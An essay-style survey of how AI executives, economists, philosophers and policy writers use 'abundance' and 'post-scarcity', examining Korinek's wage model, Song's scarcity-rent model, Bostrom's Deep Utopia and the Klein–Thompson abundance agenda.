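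In an interview at Stanford, reported in Chinese in 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, Altman compared AI with electricity, which people would use more of if it became ten times cheaper. He thought demand for intelligence had almost no limit, and that computing power would in some sense remain in short supply for as long as AI kept improving. So on his account, intelligence can be abundant, meaning plentiful and cheap, and still be scarce in the economist's sense.

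Altman is also less sure about the resulting society than about the price. At the BlackRock summit he described a future in which life keeps getting better while GDP, as economists now measure it, falls because prices keep dropping. He said that societies have long experience of managing scarcity and almost none of "managing abundance", and that capitalism has depended on a balance between labour and capital that AI could upset. He expected a painful few years. In October 2026 he told John Collison that his field had not done "a great job" of explaining why the benefits were worth the risks. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he says the public hears an offer of cheaper goods and perhaps a cure for cancer in exchange for having no job and no control over the future.

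### Hassabis and "radical abundance"

Hassabis was using "radical abundance" by November 2022, when he told TIME that such a world should have "less room for inequality". The same journalist followed up in April 2025, asking how the wealth would reach people who owned nothing and had no job (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*).

Hassabis answered by explaining what he meant by the phrase. He started with "root-node problems", whose solutions make it possible to solve many others. If AI helps scientists master fusion, ideal batteries and superconductors, he said, energy should cost "basically zero". Countries could then desalinate as much seawater as they need, and also split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rocket fuel would help open up space, and after some decades of building, people could mine asteroids. He argued that the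 world would then no longer be "zero-sum" in resources, meaning that one person could have more without another having less.

The first link in this chain has the same weakness that electricity companies found in Strauss's prediction. Even if electricity were free, a desalination plant and the pipes that carry the water inland would still cost money. Energy might become very cheap, but for its cost to be "basically zero", the reactors, batteries and cables would also have to cost almost nothing.

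Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody would get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis partly agreed, saying that people would probably still want power, that politics would have to deal with that, and that the world would need "a new political philosophy". He said it was an open question whether society could distribute the gains "fairly and widely around the world". When Perrigo suggested that workers who can no longer withhold their labour might also lose their influence over democracy, Hassabis replied that maybe society would evolve to something better. He said he had not spent much time on these matters, and that economists and philosophers should. Radical abundance, as he describes it, is a forecast about resources that leaves open who gets them.

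The phrase is also the title of Drexler's book on molecular manufacturing. Hassabis did not mention Drexler in this interview, and he described abundance as coming from energy rather than from machines that place atoms. The shared wording does not show that he took the phrase from the book.

In June 2025 he told WIRED that "if everything goes well" there should be an era of radical abundance, "a kind of golden era". Fortune (2025) quotes the interview and reports that he thought DeepMind might build AGI in five to ten years. He was more optimistic about work than Altman, and expected new and better jobs for people whose tools make them "a little bit superhuman". But he had told Perrigo that this would be the next phase, before AGI can do most things itself. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Fortune (2026), he still predicted radical abundance, but after a turbulent transition.

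### Musk, Khosla and universal high income

Tesla published its fourth "Master Plan" in September 2025, which aimed for "sustainable abundance" through robots, self-driving vehicles, solar power and batteries. Musk later changed the phrase to "amazing abundance", dropping the word that linked it to Tesla's older mission of sustainable energy.

Musk made his boldest version of the claim in July 2026, when he told *The Economist* that money would not matter by 2036. In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains Musk's argument that people want money only for goods and services, so it will lose its purpose when robots and AI produce more of both than anyone could consume. Musk had said on an earlier podcast that money "disappears as a concept", since he regards wages as a kind of database for allocating labour.

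Musk's argument overlooks that money allocates more than labour. It also determines who gets the house by the lake, and whether a tonne of copper goes into a hospital or a data centre. An economy without human workers would still need a way to make these choices, whether through prices or something else. Banks, from whose novels SpaceX took the names of its rocket-landing ships, could leave them to the Minds, but Musk would need to say who makes them in 2036. His premise that people will run out of things to want also contradicts Altman's remark about "unlimited stuff".

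The Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's forecast with a condition. He wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to his 2024 essay "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?". Lichtenberg takes Khosla to mean that producing abundance does not solve the separate problem of finding the political will to share it. On its own, the sentence could also mean that governments might hold the technology back.

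Musk made a milder forecast on 29 September 2026, when he spoke to reporters beside President Trump after a White House meeting of technology executives. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying that "by far the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance with "universal high income" in place of universal basic income. He also predicted that robots and superintelligent AI could give patients everywhere better treatment than he or the other executives get today.

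Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone that sets a floor under their living standards. Musk has contrasted it with universal high income since at least 2023, when he spoke with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, though Kanchwala notes that Musk did not explain the difference. Hilotin's explanation (2026), in *Elon Musk*, is that AI and robots would raise output so much that the economy could give everyone a far higher standard of living. That depends on cheap and reliable humanoid robots, automated factories and plentiful energy all arriving together. Even then, "universal high income" describes a result and, unlike basic income, includes no way of getting money to people. A country full of robots could afford to make everyone rich, but someone who owns no robots and has no job would get nothing from them unless the owners or the government paid.

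Musk told the reporters that jobs would change but not vanish. He gave the example of the human "computers" who once filled buildings doing calculations by hand, and cited the President's statement that unemployment had not risen. But those people could move to work that machines couldn't do, and Musk expects robots to do even surgery, which would leave much less work of that kind. An unemployment figure from 2026 is also weak evidence about jobs in a world with superintelligence.

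Musk's statements are also hard to reconcile. A high income is useful only if money still matters. Deflation, which he told *The Economist* would be the main economic problem of the period, is a fall in prices, so it also requires people to be using money. And if machines make more than anyone can consume, it is unclear why employers would still want many workers. The statements could describe successive stages, in which jobs change first, then people receive high incomes, and finally they stop using money, although ten years is a short time for all three and Musk has not said when each would begin.

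### Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attended the same White House meeting and said that AI poses "very real risks" and that discussions about how to deal with them were continuing. His best-known optimistic forecast, the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), is more about the speed of discovery than prices. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was more confident that AI would invent new technologies than that it would reduce inequality or spread growth to poor countries. The essay ends with one of Banks's Culture novels, in which Amodei admired the society's values of fairness and co-operation.

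## What economists, AI-safety writers and policy advocates mean by the terms

The company leaders said little about what would happen to wages and rents once AI could do most work, but economists have discussed this in more detail. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines post-scarcity as a hypothetical condition in which the goods that meet human needs are abundant and free to all. Korinek thinks the idea reached Silicon Valley partly through Banks's Culture novels and *Star Trek*. In economics, a good is scarce whenever its price is above zero. Korinek does not expect AGI to end scarcity in this sense, because he argues that some goods will always have a price above zero.

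A world with free food, medicine and shelter would still be post-scarcity by this definition, even if the *Mona Lisa* cost a fortune. The harder cases are needs that depend on something in fixed supply, most obviously housing, which takes up land.

### Korinek's model

Korinek starts from the usual description of an industrial economy, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*), where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, *L* is human labour, and *F* is the function that turns capital and labour into output. Labour was the bottleneck because factories could make more equipment but not more workers. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have grown with it.

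He then assumes that AGI arrives and that robots can soon do any physical job. The formula becomes *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for machines (AI computing power and robots). Because the formula adds *L* and *M*, a machine that does one worker's job is a perfect substitute for that worker. No employer would then pay the worker more than it costs to rent the machine.

Suppose *A* is 1 and output is the square root of *K* × (*L* + *M*). With 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machines, output is 100. Under competition, labour of both kinds earns half of output in this example, so the workers together earn 50. Adding 300 machines doubles output to 200, but the 100 that goes to labour is now split equally among 400 workers and machines, so the human workers together earn 25, half as much as before.

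Korinek writes that wages will fall as machines accumulate, but this does not follow from the formula alone. If the other capital in the example also quadruples, to 400 units, output is 400 and the workers earn 50, as they did at the start. Better technology would also raise their pay. But their share of output drops from a half to an eighth whether or not the other capital grows.

In a fuller model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages and growth depend heavily on whether any work remains that only people can do. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while growth settles at 18 per cent a year. If some tasks always remain for people and automation is gradual, growth stays at about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they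 recover as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again.

Korinek expects computer chips and robots to get much cheaper, because factories can make more of them. Land will stay scarce, although people can build upwards and may eventually settle beyond the Earth. Original works of art will also stay scarce, however good the copies are, because owners value an original partly for the status it confers. People may still want a human therapist, priest or footballer even if a machine performs better. Patents and copyright also make some things scarce by law, such as a medicine that costs almost nothing to produce.

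Korinek also responds to the claim, which he finds in Altman's writing, that the prices of all goods will fall dramatically. Who gets what depends on relative prices, meaning the price of one good in terms of another, and these cannot all fall at once. If a robot once cost as much as a flat and now costs as much as the flat's front door, the flat has become far more expensive measured in robots. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour.

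### When cheap goods make housing dearer

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when cheaper automated goods would push up rents. Suppose a society spends $80 on automated goods and $20 on renting a fixed stock of homes, and the goods then become 90 per cent cheaper. If people buy the same quantity of goods, they spend $8 on them and have $92 left to bid for the same homes, so rents could rise 4.6-fold. If they instead buy ten times as many goods, they still spend $80 on them, and housing spending stays at $20.

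If tenants bid all $92, they are no better off than before. They have the same goods and homes for the same $100, and the landlords collect an extra $72. Tenants who instead buy ten times as many goods gain, because their rent has not changed.

Song's model includes a third category, everything else people buy, so households would split the money they save and housing would get only part of it. The result is

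*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*).

Here *p* is the price of the fixed good and *S* its quantity, so *pS* is the total scarcity rent, the income that owners receive because nobody can readily make more of what they own. *M* is the society's total resources apart from the fixed asset, not machines as in Korinek's formula. *X* is the quantity of automated goods and *q* their price, while *β* measures how much people care about the fixed good and *γ* how much they care about everything else. Since *M*, *β* and *γ* do not change, rent rises exactly when *qX*, total spending on automated goods, falls.

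For this reason, Song counts a good as abundant only if its marginal cost, and with it the price, approaches zero and total spending on it does too. Total spending will not approach zero if people respond to lower prices by buying much more.

How consumers respond depends on how quickly the value they put on a further unit of the automated goods falls as they consume more. If consuming 1 per cent more lowers that value by more than 1 per cent, total spending on the goods drops as prices fall, and rents rise. If it lowers that value by less than 1 per cent, spending grows and rents fall. Song proves this for an economy of identical households.

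In this model, Musk's forecast is less comforting than it sounds. If machines produce more than anyone could consume, people will spend very little on the output and have more money to bid for land. Tenants would do better if Altman is right that people want "unlimited stuff", because people would then spend more on goods and have less left to bid for land.

Who gets the fixed good then depends on ownership. In Song's model, each person's share of the good is a weighted average of their share of the fixed asset and their share of the money left after buying automated goods, not counting rent from the asset. With equal weights, someone with 1 per cent of the money and no land gets 0.5 per cent of the housing, while someone with the same money and 3 per cent of the land gets 2 per cent.

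Equalising land ownership does not always make access more equal. Song simulates 200 people and measures how unequal their access is with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 as one person gets everything. Dividing the land equally cuts the coefficient from 0.23 to 0.12 if the people with the most money had also owned the most land. But it raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.12 if land had exactly made up for a lack of money, as a house can for a pensioner with a small income.

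Owners of computing power might also collect a lasting rent, but only if computing capacity keeps limiting production. If better methods let the same chips meet all demand, the rent shrinks towards zero even though the number of chips is fixed.

All the numbers in Song's paper come from simulations that use no data from a real economy. The model also assumes competition. A monopolist could keep the price of an automated good high even if the good cost almost nothing to make, and customers would then not get the 90 per cent price cut.

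### Power and purpose

AI-safety writers and the overlapping online "rationalist" community often use "post-scarcity" to mean a world in which AI does the work and everyone's material needs are met. They disagree about whether the technology would lead to such a world and whether people would like living in it.

Sceptics among them point out that a donor can already save a life for about $5,000, yet people in poor countries still die of preventable diseases. They argue that rich countries could pay to prevent these deaths but spend the money on other things, partly because people compete for status and power. More output would not change that by itself, and the sceptics see no plan for sharing abundance with people who lose their jobs to AI.

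Others reply that greater wealth has already helped the poor a great deal. Life expectancy has risen enormously, and many people whom modern societies neglect would have starved a century ago. Giving also gets easier as societies get richer, because the same gift takes a smaller share of the donor's income. The historical evidence is good, but it comes from a period when employers needed workers and armies needed soldiers, so it is a weaker guide to a world that needs neither.

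The situation the sceptics describe fits what the blog Continuations, written by a venture capitalist, calls "sufficiency", which means having enough of something to meet human needs, even if nobody has yet worked out how to meet them. The blog keeps "abundance" for meeting wants as well. The writer believes abundance is achievable in the long run, but complains that people who talk about AI abundance avoid questions of power, including the power that superintelligent machines would hold.

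The dispute about purpose is harder to settle. Sceptics say people need to feel useful and to have some standing among others. AI could take away their usefulness, and it cannot create more high rank, because rank is a positional good. Others reply that retired people often find purpose without a job, and that for most of history people have looked for standing among family, friends and neighbours rather than in the wider world. Retirement is an imperfect comparison, though, because most retired people can look back on decades in which somebody needed their work.

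### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be if people developed superintelligence safely and used it well. He had earlier written about how superintelligence might go wrong.

Smith's review, *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists the book's five kinds of utopia. The first has better government and culture. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are plentiful, but people still have to work to use them. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to work. In a post-instrumental utopia, people don't need to make an effort for any practical purpose, even a private one. In a plastic utopia, they can reshape their bodies and minds as they like. Bookchin's kind of post-scarcity would have required the first two together, since he wanted both plenty and an end to hierarchy.

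Smith uses Bill Gates to illustrate the difference between the end of work and the end of useful effort. Gates does not need a job, but he still has to brush his teeth and exercise to stay healthy. In a post-instrumental world, a machine or a pill would make both unnecessary.

The philosopher Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains why Bostrom thinks this difference matters. Bostrom considers the loss of jobs, which he calls "shallow redundancy", the easier problem. A society could respond by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, much as Keynes hoped people would learn to use leisure well. "Deep redundancy" would undermine many of those pastimes too. For example, there would be no practical reason to study a language if a machine could write it into your brain.

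Some wants would go unmet even amid plenty. In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagined two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of growth can satisfy both. But he pointed out that wanting more gives no one a reason to work if AI does every job better and more cheaply, so he expects close to full unemployment, with a few exceptions, even among people with unlimited appetites. Altman expects new wants to create new jobs. By Bostrom's argument, they can do so only if people still do the work better or more cheaply than machines, or if customers want a person to do it.

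The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls Bostrom's label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading, because land and positional goods would still be limited and housing could absorb much of the new wealth. The complaint about the word is fair, but it does not affect his argument about purpose, since his yacht example shows that he expects some scarcity to remain.

Part of Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy is "artificial purpose". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they choose a goal that rules this out, and people in utopia could set themselves goals that rule out asking an AI. He adds that their lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that loving what is good might give a person's life meaning even if they produce no good themselves. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but unfinished, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh these rich experiences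 against a loss of meaning.

### Klein and Thompson's "abundance"

The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson use "abundance" for a more immediate goal that does not depend on AGI. Their book *Abundance* came out in March 2025, thirteen years after Diamandis and Kotler's book of the same name. It argues that the United States has made it too hard to build homes, clean energy and infrastructure, and that better government could fix this. Klein had called this programme "supply-side progressivism" in 2021. In his view, progressives had concentrated on helping people pay for scarce things and had paid too little attention to why those things were scarce.

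A rent subsidy would give tenants more money to bid for the same homes, and much of it would end up with landlords. If the society built twice as many homes, the rent on each would rise 2.3-fold instead of 4.6-fold, even if people spent the full $92 on housing. Song's result depends on a stock that cannot grow, but Klein and Thompson's central argument is that much of the housing shortage comes from rules that a government could change, although changing them would not give everyone the best location.

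The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, says AI firms are using the abundance agenda to obtain public subsidies and scarce energy. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres' demand for power would grow by 160 per cent by 2030. Klein and Thompson want to cut reliance on fossil fuels from 60 per cent in 2022 to almost nothing. But the argument for building faster also suits politicians who want more coal and gas, and in April 2025 the Trump administration used demand from data centres to justify more coal mining. The institute says the agenda's supporters do not take this problem seriously.

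Supporters' fullest reply is Leyden's *The missing tech case for how we create an era of abundance*, although it does not address the institute directly. Leyden argues that AI and cheap clean energy belong in Klein and Thompson's programme. The price of electricity from solar power plants fell by 88 per cent in 15 years, and each doubling of the number of panels produced cuts their cost by about 20 per cent. Extra demand can therefore make clean power cheaper for everyone if solar farms meet it. Leyden also expects AI to reduce the cost of health care and university teaching, which have become expensive because they need so much skilled labour.

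He is less convincing about his own house in California, where he says energy now costs him nothing because his solar panels are paid off. He had to buy the panels and will eventually have to replace them. Electricity companies long ago raised the same objection to Strauss.

The institute's criticism of how companies use the word is persuasive, but it doesn't show that building more is a mistake. If data centres are coming anyway and the power supply doesn't grow, they will compete with households for electricity and push up bills. A government could make clean power easier to build and require data centres to pay for the plants and cables they need. The institute has a good case against governments that offer data centres subsidies or coal power instead.

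### Cassidy's question and the charge of hype

In *The New Yorker* in January 2026, the journalist John Cassidy asked what would happen if the benefits of AI went mostly to the companies and investors that own it. He noted that Karl Marx was one of the first people to write about abundance in an economic context. In 1875 Marx described a future communist society in which co-operative wealth would flow "more abundantly". Marx thought people would have to replace capitalism before this could happen, whereas the investors Cassidy had in mind expect abundance to come from companies they own.

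Korinek's model contains a good answer to Cassidy. When output grows that fast, a government could compensate workers with a "small sliver" of it, in Korinek's words. In the example with 300 machines, workers' pay fell from 50 to 25 while total output rose from 100 to 200. A transfer of 25, an eighth of the new output, would restore the workers' old income and still leave the owners with 150, three times their original income. A slightly larger transfer would leave both groups better off than before.

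Korinek acknowledges that the politics may be difficult. Instead of a wage that an employer paid because he needed them, workers would have a payment that a later government could cut. Even a payment equal to their old wage might not cover the same home if rents had risen as Song describes. Transfers are a good answer to whether society could afford to share the gains, but Cassidy also asks whether the owners would allow it.

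Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, studies statements by leading promoters of AGI and is more sceptical of their promises. Ordinary hype about a product tends to end in disappointment within a few years. In "deep hype", the promised transformation of civilisation is so distant and vaguely defined that nobody can check it now, so the promise can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer. Promises of post-scarcity fit this description well, and the people who make them often run companies that need a great deal of capital.

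A forecast may still be true when the person making it wants to raise money, and some of these forecasts can be checked. Musk gave a date, 2036, for the end of money. Altman's claim about falling prices was specific enough to compare with Epoch AI's measurements. OpenAI's definition of abundance sets no threshold, so it is closer to what Belsunces Gonçalves describes. Song's test is stricter and can be applied before AGI, since anyone with the accounts can check whether spending on an automated good is shrinking. The AI used by OpenAI's researchers did not pass this test in 2026, because their daily use grew far faster than prices fell.
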